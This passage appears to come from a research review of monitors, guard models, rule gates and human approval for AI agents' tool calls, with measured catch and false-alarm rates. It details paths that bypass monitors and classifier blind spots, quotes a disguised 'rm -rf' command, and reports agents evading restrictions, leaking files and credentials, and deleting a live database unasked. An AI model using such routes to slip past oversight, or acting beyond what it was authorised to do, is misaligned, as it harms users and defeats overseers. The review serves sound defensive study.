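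## How well monitors catch single unsafe calls

### Labelling a call before it runs

Most monitors judge one call at a time, after the agent proposes it and before the scaffold runs it. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes such a monitor as taking in the proposed call and the agent's reasoning for it, the earlier calls and their results, the user's request, and the descriptions of the available tools. The monitor then labels the proposed call safe, controversial or unsafe. It can use the history, as the temporal rules do, but it judges only the newest call.

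Mou and colleagues sort unsafe calls by cause (a harmful user request or a prompt injection) and by form (a tool that is harmful in itself or an ordinary tool with dangerous arguments). In one test run, the agent has access to a tool named "DestructiveMaintenance", described as managing patients' data "without detection". The name alone is a warning, whereas a call to "send_email" is suspicious only if the recipient or the content is wrong.

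The TS-Bench test has 7,188 labelled calls from recorded runs of AgentHarm, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench. Agent Security Bench is a set of prompt-injection tests for agents in fields such as law and medicine.

One of these runs closely resembles the handshake picture. The user asks for an image of two invented politicians shaking hands, then a video of them talking, and then a post on X claiming the video is real. TS-Bench labels the video-generation call "controversial" and the posting call "unsafe". The agent's caption begins "Check out this real video", so a monitor can recognise the deception from the text. A caption like "Lunch on Friday" would provide much less evidence of it.

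### TS-Guard's three judgments

Mou and colleagues also trained a guard model, TS-Guard, from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. TS-Guard writes a short analysis and then judges, in order, whether the user's request is harmful, whether a third party's attack led to the proposed call, and how harmful the call itself is, on a scale of 0, 0.5 or 1.

They used reinforcement learning. The model writes 16 answers to each training example, a program scores them against the correct labels, and training makes the better answers more likely. Each wrong judgment costs a third of a point:

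```text
reward = 1 − ⅓·(request wrong) − ⅓·(attack wrong) − ⅓·(call wrong)
```

Each bracket is 1 if the judgment is wrong and 0 if it is right. An answer that rates the call correctly but blames the user for an attacker's instruction gets two judgments wrong and scores one third. When Mou and colleagues rewarded only the final rating, the model did worse and raised more false alarms.

### TS-Guard's results on TS-Bench

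Each cell in the table gives the share of unsafe calls that the monitor caught, then the share of safe calls that it wrongly flagged. Controversial calls count as unsafe. Mou and colleagues report the first figure directly, and the second follows from their accuracy scores and the number of calls in each set.

| Monitor | AgentHarm runs | Agent Security Bench runs | AgentDojo runs |
|---|---|---|---|
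| TS-Guard | 97%, 46% | 94%, 4% | 89%, 7% |
| GPT-4o | 96%, 78% | 60%, 29% | 100%, 62% |
| ShieldAgent-THU | 96%, 91% | 52%, 37% | 97%, 54% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 81%, 18% | 15%, 8% | 22%, 4% |

GPT-4o caught every unsafe call in the AgentDojo runs, but it also flagged most of the safe ones. Once an injected instruction appears in the history, many models flag whatever the agent does next, including work the user asked for. Llama Guard 3, which Meta trained to moderate conversations, instead misses most calls that result from an injection.

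TS-Guard did best overall, but it wrongly flagged nearly half of the safe calls in the AgentHarm runs. This may be because its training set had few safe examples of this kind. Only 123 of the 673 training calls from a similar dataset without injections were safe. Its score on Agent Security Bench probably overstates its ability, since Mou and colleagues trained it on three of that benchmark's ten fields and tested it on the other seven. The tools and requests differed, but the attacks had the same form.

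The results also depend on which ratings trigger an alarm. This is clear on the AgentDojo set because it has no controversial calls. If a rating of 0.5 is enough to trigger an alarm, TS-Guard catches 89% of the unsafe calls and wrongly flags 7% of the safe ones. If only a rating of 1 counts, it catches 53% and wrongly flags 0.8%.

Some of the labels are questionable. In the AgentHarm runs, human experts picked out the harmful tools, and every other call made for a harmful request counts as controversial, even an ordinary search, so these labels partly describe the request rather than the call. For AgentDojo, GPT-4o sorted the tools into those that serve the user's task and those that serve the attacker's. Mou and colleagues left out calls that served the attacker but changed nothing in the environment. This presumably removed calls that only looked up private information, which are among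 the harder calls to judge.

TS-Guard takes 1.36 seconds per check, compared with 1.98 for GPT-4o and 8.75 for AGrail, which reasons through a checklist. A delay of 1.36 seconds is acceptable before a payment, but in a phone conversation it alone is longer than the pause a caller expects.

### Sending the verdict back to the agent

When a monitor detects an unsafe call, it can stop the whole run, as the open-source system LlamaFirewall does. Mou and colleagues instead return TS-Guard's analysis to the agent and let it choose another step. They call this arrangement TS-Flow. With GPT-4o as the agent, they got these results on AgentDojo:

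| | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 56.2% | 26.9% |
| LlamaFirewall with TS-Guard, which stops the run | 1.0% | 20.8% |
| TS-Flow, which returns advice | 1.2% | 42.8% |

Both arrangements stopped nearly all the attacks, but the agent completed twice as many tasks in the one that gave it advice. With advice, it even completed more tasks than it did without a monitor, because an unmonitored agent often pursued the attacker's goal and never finished the user's task.

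The benefit was smaller for an agent that attackers hijacked less often. With Qwen2.5-14B, the attack success rate fell from 17.6% to 1.8%, while task completion hardly changed, going from 42.6% to 42.7% in one of the paper's tables and to 41.7% in another.

TS-Guard protected the Qwen agent better when the agent received its full analysis rather than only its rating. Indirect injection attacks in Agent Security Bench succeeded against the agent 86.5% of the time without a monitor, 26.0% with only the rating, and 7.0% with the full analysis. But on AgentDojo, the monitor's advice increased the amount of text the agent had to read by 89% for Qwen and 36% for GPT-4o.

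TS-Flow relies on the agent to use the advice, and Mou and colleagues acknowledge that agents sometimes fail to use it. The attacks also come from benchmarks older than TS-Guard, so nobody wrote them to evade it. In the *AutoDojo* tests, tailored attacks got past a filter that had stopped every fixed attack.

### Rule-based gates: Aegis and AgentTrust

A rule-based gate is much faster than a guard model because it only compares text with patterns. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a gate that pauses the agent at each tool call and extracts all the text from the arguments, including deeply nested text. The gate then searches this text for 22 patterns in seven categories, such as database attacks, shell commands and sensitive file names, and applies the company's own policies. It can allow the call, block it, or hold it for up to five minutes while a person decides.

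In one Aegis example, a user asks for a summary of customer feedback, and an injected instruction makes the agent propose a database command that also deletes the audit log. Aegis blocks the command before it runs, whereas software that only records calls would log the deletion after the agent had attempted it.

Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the test and wrongly stopped 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. All six were database queries with an "or" condition, which also appears in a common type of database attack. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds.

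The gate's perfect score on 48 attacks is weaker evidence than it looks, because a gate that misses 6% of attacks would still catch all 48 in a random sample about one time in twenty. Yuan and colleagues also chose the attacks from known techniques rather than at random, and they acknowledge that the gate may miss new variants.

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) tests a larger set of 170 rules. AgentTrust can allow an action, warn about it, block it or send it for review. Before it applies the rules, it rewrites disguised commands in plain form. For example, `r=rm; $r -rf /` tries to delete everything on a computer, but a simple search for "rm -rf" wouldn't find it.

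Yang compared AgentTrust with simpler and slower methods on 300 actions. The table gives the error rates on the 133 actions he labelled harmless and the 129 he labelled for blocking.

| Method | Harmless actions wrongly flagged | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 simple patterns | 0% | 88.4% |
| AgentTrust's rules | 2.3% | 5.4% |
| AgentTrust's rules, with DeepSeek-V3 as a second judge | 9.0% | 0.8% |
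| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Adding a language model to the rules reduced the missed actions from seven to one, but raised the false alarms from three to twelve. It also increased the median delay from about 2 milliseconds to 1.5 seconds. Yang recommends using both where a missed attack would be very harmful, and the rules alone where constant interruptions would annoy the user.

On a second set of 630 actions, AgentTrust's rules missed 6.4% of the dangerous ones, or 15.7% without the step that rewrites disguised commands. But when the rules failed on an action in this set, Yang added a rule for it and kept the action in the test, so he doesn't claim that the score predicts performance on new cases. By default, AgentTrust allows an action if no rule or pattern matches it, so a danger that nobody has thought of gets through, as in SafeGate.

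Rules about format and permissions also let some injected instructions through. *Guarded Tool-Using LLM Agents for Incident Response* measures this in a simulator where an agent repairs computer systems. Injected commands succeeded 64% of the time without a gate and 4% of the time with a gate that checked only policy and format. A gate that also looked for injections stopped all of them, but the agent needed 4.7 steps instead of 2.4 to contain a problem. The simulator used a scripted planner instead of a real language model, so these figures are better evidence about the gates than about any agent.

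### Guardrails that advise first and alert a person last

The gates described so far check mainly for attacks and dangerous commands. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on the agent's own mistakes. Its benchmark has 580 office tasks, such as managing a calendar or answering a customer. The tools work normally in 398 of them, and in the other 182 they return errors, incomplete data, several possible matches or injected instructions.

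Even the best of the six models failed about a quarter of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5's most common failure was leaving out a necessary call, for example by creating a calendar event without first checking for conflicts. This kind of failure is hard for a monitor to catch because a missing call leaves no message to inspect.

Naik and colleagues built three guardrails that run together before each tool step. One checks whether the arguments are complete and make sense, one looks for a necessary call that the agent has skipped, and one looks for irrelevant or repeated calls. If all three checks pass, the call goes ahead. Otherwise, the agent receives advice, such as the name of a missing value, and can retry up to twice. If the problem remains, the system blocks the call, alerts a person, and gives them the whole history and all the advice.

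Naik and colleagues call the guardrails rule-based, but all three run on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they are closer to guard models.

Naik and colleagues tested the guardrails with Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent. With the guardrails, it completed 30 of the 151 tasks it had failed without them, and failed 2 of the 429 it had completed, which they report as a false-positive rate of 0.5%. This rate is not comparable with Aegis's 1.2%, because GuardianAgentBench doesn't count a wrongly flagged call as a false positive if the agent still finishes the task. Some of the 30 recoveries may be luck, since the agent would probably complete a few of the failed tasks if it tried them again without guardrails.

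The guardrails raised all six models' scores by 2.8 to 7.7 points. Safety instructions in the system prompt were less effective for every model and slightly lowered GPT-5.2 Pro's score. Naik and colleagues don't report how often the guardrails alerted a person, which a company would need to know before hiring someone to handle the alerts.

### Who writes the tests

Most of these monitors were tested on actions written by the people who built them. Yang wrote AgentTrust's rules, its 300 test actions and their labels, and he offers commercial licences for the software. He took some precautions, such as excluding from his main results four rules that match invented website names. Including them would have raised AgentTrust's accuracy from 95% to 97%.

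Seven of the eight GuardianAgentBench researchers, including Naik, work at Vectara, which sells an agent platform. Their benchmark includes that platform, although they tested the guardrails on another one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped create the tasks, scored the agents and ran the guardrails. If the model gets a certain kind of task wrong, the guardrails could push the agent towards the wrong answer and the judge could then mark that answer correct. People reviewed every task and agreed with the judge in 56 of 60 sampled cases, so the problem is probably limited.

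Readers can rely less on peer review here than in older fields. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 71 works on tracing what agents do, 17 of which were preprints that had not been peer reviewed. The preprints were concentrated in a few areas, including systems that enforce rules while an agent runs, and Wang and colleagues advise readers to give less weight to conclusions about those areas.

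These tests include almost no calls to speech or media tools. TS-Bench has a few image and video calls from AgentHarm, but AgentTrust's tests consist of commands, file operations and network requests, and GuardianAgentBench covers office work. A call that makes a cloned voice read an ordinary sentence would match none of Aegis's seven categories. The catch rates in these tests are therefore very weak evidence of how well a monitor would protect someone from a fake recording.

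### Why most alarms would be false

A monitor's error rates don't directly give the chance that an alarm is real. That also depends on how common unsafe calls are:

```text
share of alarms that are real = (u × c) / (u × c + (1 − u) × f)
```

Here u is the share of calls that are unsafe, c is the share of unsafe calls that the monitor catches, and f is the share of safe calls that it wrongly flags.

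Suppose an agent makes a million calls, 1 in 10,000 is unsafe, and the monitor catches 90% of the unsafe ones. Suppose it also wrongly flags 1.2% of the safe calls, as Aegis did in its test. The 1-in-10,000 and 90% rates are invented for illustration. The monitor would catch 90 of the 100 unsafe calls, but it would also flag about 12,000 of the 999,900 safe ones. Only 90 of about 12,090 alarms, or 0.7%, would be real.

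The same monitor looks much better when unsafe calls are more common:

| Unsafe calls | Real alarms per million calls | False alarms per million calls | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 11,880 | 43% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 11,988 | 7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 11,999 | 0.7% |

The share of calls that count as unsafe ranges from 29% to 72% across the three parts of TS-Bench, so accuracy on such a test is a poor guide to how well a monitor would work in ordinary use.

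At 30 seconds per alarm, a reviewer would need about 100 hours to read all the alarms in the last row. Only about one in 134 is real, so someone who dismissed every alarm without reading it would be right more than 99% of the time, and even a conscientious reviewer would find it hard to stay alert.

Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but makes the monitor miss more unsafe calls. If 1 in 10,000 calls is unsafe and TS-Guard performs as it did on AgentDojo, flagging only the highest rating would cut false alarms from about 74,000 to 8,000 per million calls. But the monitor would miss 47 of the 100 unsafe calls instead of 11, and still under 1% of alarms would be real.

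For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor in the example could wrongly flag at most about 9 in 100,000 safe calls. To show a rate that low with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 33,000 safe calls in a row without a false alarm, while Aegis's test had 500 safe calls.

A company can still reduce the number of alarms a person has to read. False alarms often share a cause, as Aegis's six did, and Yuan and colleagues suggest adjusting the rules for the tool concerned. This would remove those alarms but could also let a real attack through that tool. The company could also send the advice to the agent first, as TS-Flow and the GuardianAgentBench guardrails do, and alert a person only if the agent persists. If this resolved nine in ten of the false alarms and none of the real ones, the reviewer would read about 1,290 alarms instead of 12,090, and 7% of them would be real. The same arithmetic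 applies to the monitors that AI laboratories run on their own agents.

### Actions that never reach the monitor

All these catch rates apply only when the monitor sees the unsafe action. Aegis, for example, doesn't protect against a program that contacts a tool directly instead of going through the software Aegis watches.

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect and identifies which of them a monitor could check from different positions. The highest position is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which programs go through to reach files and the network.

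| Position of the checkpoint | Paths it should check, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| A gateway in front of remote tools | 1 |
| A gateway that also handles tools on the same computer | 3 |
| Inside the software that runs the agent | 5 |
| The kernel | 13 |

Whether a monitor covers some of the remaining paths depends on how a company sets up its system. But five paths bypass every monitor outside the kernel. One is a background program that keeps running after the call that started it has ended. If an agent starts a program that posts a picture an hour later, a monitor inside the agent's software could check the command that starts the program but not the post. The other four are tasks that the agent hands to the computer's scheduler, direct file operations by a tool inside the agent's own process, messages passed through another program on the same computer, and requests that a tool sends back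 to the agent's software.

To test the analysis, Toyoda and colleagues replayed 15 fixed actions on working systems and compared each monitor's records with those of a separate sensor in the kernel. They used no language model, so every system faced the same actions. A gateway combined with the agent software's own permission checks checked all seven tool calls. The other eight actions, which included writing files, starting programs and opening network connections, took effect unchecked.

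ActPlane, the kernel monitor tested, checked fewer actions than its position in the kernel allows. It checked seven of the 15 actions, allowing six and stopping one. It missed all seven tool calls because it had no sensor on the channel that carried them, and it missed one network message because of a known gap.

The 15 actions cover only four of the 15 paths, so most of the analysis is still untested, and the share of missed actions in this test is not an estimate for real agents. But actions that bypass the checkpoint limit how many unsafe actions a monitor can catch. If half of an agent's unsafe actions bypass it, a monitor that catches 90% of the unsafe actions it sees will catch only 45% of the total. In these results, "checked" means that the monitor had a chance to decide, whether or not it decided correctly.

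Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining monitors at different levels, because a kernel monitor gets much less information about what an action means than a monitor inside the agent's software does. A kernel monitor can detect that a program opened a certain file, but not which tool or request caused it to. If an agent saved a cloned voice as an audio file, the kernel monitor could record the file's name and location, while the monitor inside the agent's software could read the script and voice setting in the call that produced the file.

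## What approval and monitoring look like in deployed systems

Checks only work if users leave them on, and laboratory tests can't measure how often users switch them off. The most detailed figures on everyday use come from companies that make agents, and most of those figures concern programming.

### What the standard recommends and what products offer

The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol, which follows one from November 2025 (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026), still only recommends human approval of tool calls. It also recommends that applications show users which tools the model can call and signal each call as it happens. Its security advice mentions confirmation only for "sensitive" operations, and developers have to decide which those are. The protocol requires applications to distrust a tool's description of its own behaviour unless it comes from a trusted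 server, so developers can't always rely on these descriptions to decide.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, offers most of the options in other products. It works on the developer's computer, where it can change files and run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system).

| Setting | What happens when the agent proposes a command |
|---|---|
| Ask each time | The command waits until the user approves or rejects it |
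| Always allow | Commands that match the user's rule run at once |
| Auto mode | A classifier, which is a kind of guard model, allows or blocks the command |
| Bypass permissions | Commands run without any prompt |

Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change and shell command, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains. On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on three of the company's plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An October 22 update announced the same change for most Claude apps, although the published test results cover only Claude Code.

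OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has an Auto-review mode and a Full Access mode. UiPath's desktop agent, Delegate, lets users approve trusted applications, such as Excel, in advance and block categories of websites, such as banking.

### How often people approve

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, also from Anthropic, gave an earlier figure of 93%.

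Agents run many commands without asking the user for approval. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Depending on how Anthropic's percentages are read, between half and nearly all of these users had a rule so broad that it allowed almost anything. For example, a rule that permits only Python commands still lets the agent delete files or send data to a stranger, because a Python program can do both. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed.

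Most proposed commands are harmless, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. A high approval rate therefore doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they read plans more closely than single commands. But users may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the 39% doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step.

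### Approval fatigue

People who have approved many harmless prompts tend to stop reading them, a pattern known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that it appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch.

The best evidence on whether people catch dangerous commands in permission prompts comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on programming tasks in a test environment and did not know which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it would not run anything dangerous.

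Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the dangerous command, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat.

Fatigue during the session can't be the whole explanation, because the testers missed more than four in five dangerous commands even at the start. Some may not have recognised the danger, and none of them were risking their own files. Developers working on their own projects might do better, but the experiment can't show by how much.

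Only six testers rejected a command that auto mode allowed. Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 dangerous commands instead of 937. In this experiment, the human check added almost nothing to the automatic one.

### From approving to interrupting

Users supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from the moment the agent starts working until it stops.)

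Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise agents, but have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This is plausible, though other explanations are possible. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. The comparison also covers only people who joined after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by early 2026 was an unusually heavy user and may have worked differently from the start.

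People usually interrupt Claude for reasons other than catching an unsafe action. The most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. In 17%, they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. About 11% of its stops were requests for approval or confirmation. These requests can prompt a human check when the agent is unsure, but they don't help when it is confidently wrong.

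Anthropic also had Claude examine 998,481 tool calls from agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Human involvement fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. About 8,000 calls (0.8%) appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

The 73% figure is probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement when there was none. It also isn't an approval rate, since a person who wrote a message earlier in the conversation may count as involved without having seen the tool call.

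### How auto mode decides

In auto mode, Claude Code can read files and edit those inside the project folder without a check, since the user can review and undo the edits. A classifier checks riskier calls, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.

Anthropic's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. Anthropic left out the explanations so that they couldn't lead the classifier to a bad decision, and the results so that instructions injected into a web page wouldn't reach it. A separate program scans tool results for such instructions and warns the agent if it finds any.

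If the user writes "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel job abc123, a classifier that doesn't see tool results can't check whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it. It also couldn't examine a generated picture or recording, because those are tool results.

The classifier's fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If that answer is to block, a slower second stage reasons about the same material and makes the final decision. Anthropic measured the classifier's errors on 10,000 real calls by its employees, 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

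| | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% is imprecise because it is based on only 52 overeager actions, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For instance, a request to "clean up" proposed code doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the code's history.

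When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user, or stops if no user is present. The agent can therefore handle most false alarms by retrying, without involving a person. This matters when unsafe calls are rare, because false alarms can then make up a large share of blocks.

In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to post it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the call and asked the user what to do.

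Anthropic also mentions that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, include a blocked call. It treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but the figure alone doesn't show whether the blocks were useful or mistaken. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless calls, about 10% of sessions with 26 harmless calls would contain at least one false alarm.

### Outside tests and flagged sessions

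Two outside firms tested auto mode for Anthropic. One of them, the AI safety company Apollo Research, inserted artificial attacks into recorded programming sessions. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks at first, and 7% after Anthropic changed it in response. Anthropic warns that the 7% doesn't apply to ordinary use, because Apollo built the attacks to find weaknesses.

Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against several models. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models with permissions bypassed, so auto mode's classifier had almost no successful attacks to prevent. The Codex results are better evidence that automatic review helps. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time in Full Access mode and 5.83% in Auto-review mode. OpenAI has since released a newer version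 of Auto-review.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model judged that 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. (Serious here means at least as bad as deleting rows from a database that a live product uses.)

This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own modes, and those doing risky work may well have preferred to approve each step. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, that mode's percentage would fall even if users suffered just as much harm.

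### The case for fewer prompts, and the case against

Anthropic argues that people need to be able to intervene when it matters but don't need to approve every action. It opposes rules that would require such approval, saying they would slow users down without necessarily making them safer. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) adds that reviewing each command becomes a bottleneck when sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

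A company can also reduce permission prompts by limiting what the agent can access. Anthropic gave Claude Code a sandbox, an enclosed environment where the agent can read files and write inside its workspace but has no network access by default. This cut permission prompts by 84%. The sandbox enforces the same limits however many commands the agent runs.

The strongest objection is that careful review still has advantages. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action, and recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems. It also has a commercial interest in agents that run longer, so its comparison of people and classifiers needs independent confirmation.

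Anthropic notes that watching an agent and interrupting it works only if users are attentive and know enough about the technology to notice that something is going wrong. This becomes harder as agents write more complicated commands and several work at once. Interrupting an agent also doesn't recall an email it has already sent or a video it has already published.

Sometimes neither an approval prompt nor a classifier stops a harmful action. In an internal exercise, a researcher persuaded an Anthropic employee to run Claude Code with instructions that secretly included sending login credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 repeated runs. Because the instructions came from the user, they looked authorised. Only limits on which files the agent could read, or where it could send data, would have reliably stopped it.

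It makes sense to drop approval prompts for actions that are easy to undo and keep them for the few that aren't, such as payments and publication. The tester experiment gives this some support, since people caught dangerous commands more often when they had seen fewer prompts. But they caught only 17% at best, so fewer prompts alone wouldn't make human approval reliable.

### How OpenAI reviews its own coding agents

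Auto mode decides whether to allow a call before it runs, while OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviews trajectories afterwards. When OpenAI described the system in 2026, the monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of the company's most capable models. It read everything the agent had seen and done, including its reasoning and tool calls. The system covered 99.9% of OpenAI's internal coding traffic and sent the more serious cases to people within 30 minutes.

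SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of trajectories over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered an alert of moderate severity, and many of those came from tests by staff. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which covers behaviour such as coherent scheming. If each conversation was a separate trajectory, at most about one in 10,000 produced a moderate alert, few enough that OpenAI's staff could realistically review them.

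The monitor detected agents disguising commands to get around restrictions, trying to upload files to the public internet, and trying to inject instructions into their users' prompts. OpenAI found no evidence of motives beyond completing the task. Their behaviour resembles the overeager behaviour that Anthropic describes, in which an agent pursues the user's goal but goes beyond what the user authorised.

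The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, and found others they hadn't reported. How much this proves depends partly on the number of reports. If there were only three, a monitor that caught half of all problems would still catch all three one time in eight. Employees also tend to report problems that are easy to notice, and those are probably easy for a monitor to catch too.

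OpenAI also runs other monitors, including older models, on the same trajectories, because a monitor can share blind spots with the agents it checks. Its results come from programming work inside the company and predate its later models, so they are weak evidence about the agents that customers use today.

Reviewing an agent's whole trajectory afterwards gives a monitor more information and more time than checking before each call. But if the agent publishes a recording in a cloned voice and a person sees the alert half an hour later, others may have copied the recording before that person can delete it. OpenAI hopes to make its monitor fast enough to check some actions before they take effect.

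### Meta's Sentinel

Meta released Muse, a personal agent for the general public, in the United States in September 2026. It can send emails, book travel, buy things and negotiate on the user's behalf, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. Meta (2026) describes three safeguards relevant to its tool calls: a separate system called Sentinel, permission from the user before sensitive actions, and an audit trail.

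Muse runs on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's cloud. Sentinel runs on the same machine, but Meta keeps the two apart at the system level. When Muse proposes an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or asks the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). SiliconANGLE reports that Sentinel checks whether an existing policy authorises the action.

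Users can let Muse read their email without letting it send any, and can limit a permission to one task, one transaction or a certain period. Meta executives told Axios that constant permission requests could lead people to approve them reflexively. Muse therefore requests approval for more sensitive actions, such as purchases, and proceeds with lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised.

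Meta claims that nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval. If that is true, Sentinel also checks what background programs send to the internet, which a monitor of tool calls would miss. It wouldn't prevent damage inside the virtual machine, such as a deleted file.

A permission can still cover more than the user intended. In a case an outside researcher reported to Anthropic, hidden instructions in a file led its Claude Cowork agent to send a user's files to an attacker's account. The data went through Anthropic's web address, which was on the approved list because the product needs it. Anthropic fixed the problem by checking whose account each request used as well as its destination. Sentinel's policies would need similar detail, since a user who lets Muse send email hasn't agreed to every recipient or attachment.

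The audit trail lists what Muse has done and what it plans to do. Users can stop a planned action if they read about it in time, and they can use the record of past actions to find mistakes and perhaps reverse them. Meta calls the trail complete. Its announcement describes how Meta intends the safeguards to work but gives no error rates for Sentinel and no figures on how often users read the trail, so it is weaker evidence than a measurement of how the safeguards perform.

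### Failures that nobody noticed

Outsiders can't recalculate most of these figures, because only the companies have the underlying conversations. Privacy rules prevented Anthropic's researchers from reading the conversations behind their study of autonomy, so they relied on Claude's classifications. The firms that Anthropic hired could test the classifier with their own attacks, but they couldn't check how often users approve prompts or how many harmful calls occur in ordinary use.

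The companies can count only the failures they detect. Anthropic's 52 overeager actions, for example, came from sessions in which an employee rejected the action or somebody flagged it later. If an agent sent a file to the wrong person and nobody noticed, the set wouldn't include that case. The 17% miss rate therefore applies to failures that people found, and the rate for less obvious ones could be higher.

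Anthropic points out that when an injected instruction leads an agent to leak data, the log may show only a successful, authorised call. A monitor that reads the whole trajectory has a better chance of finding the instruction, but it still has to recognise it as injected.

A company could estimate the number of unnoticed failures by having people review a random sample of trajectories that no monitor flagged. If the reviewers examined 3,000 and found no failure, the company could be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 unflagged trajectories contained a failure the reviewers would recognise. Ten million unflagged trajectories could still include up to 10,000 with such a failure.

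## Case reports of tool calls that went wrong

Some failures that no monitor caught have become public because a victim posted about them or a developer reviewed old records. Each case proves that a particular failure is possible and shows how it happened, but it can't show how common the failure is, since nobody counted the similar calls that ended well.

The known cases are also a selected sample. Fortune (2026) reported in September that no US law required OpenAI to disclose this kind of misbehaviour by its agents. The public therefore hears mostly about failures that a company chose to publish or an outsider happened to notice.

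### A production database deleted in one call

In spring 2026, PocketOS's coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database that the company's customers depended on. PocketOS makes software for car rental companies, and its founder, Jer Crane, describes customers who can't operate without it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

According to Crane's account, retold in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, the agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when it found a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. The volume turned out to hold the live data, and the whole incident took nine seconds.

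Abdelwahab gives Railway's account of the incident in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found a Railway token, which works like a password, on the user's computer. Railway's programming interface handled the agent's deletion request like one from any other script and deleted the volume immediately. A person who deleted the same volume in Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it.

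The token also gave access to everything in the account. Railway offers tokens limited to one project or one environment. With a token for only the test environment, the call would presumably have failed regardless of what the agent guessed. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's setup process didn't make it obvious which kind of token to choose.

Crane and Railway disagree about the damage and where the blame lies. Crane wrote that the call deleted the database and all its volume-level backups. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and Railway later recovered all the data. Crane faults Railway for not asking for confirmation. Abdelwahab focuses on the agent's poor understanding of what it was deleting, although Tom's Hardware interprets his post as admitting some culpability.

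Much of the press coverage quoted the agent's "confession" that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and hadn't checked. This is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a model writes such an explanation afterwards, when asked, and it would probably sound just as convincing if it were inaccurate. The request that Railway received is much better evidence.

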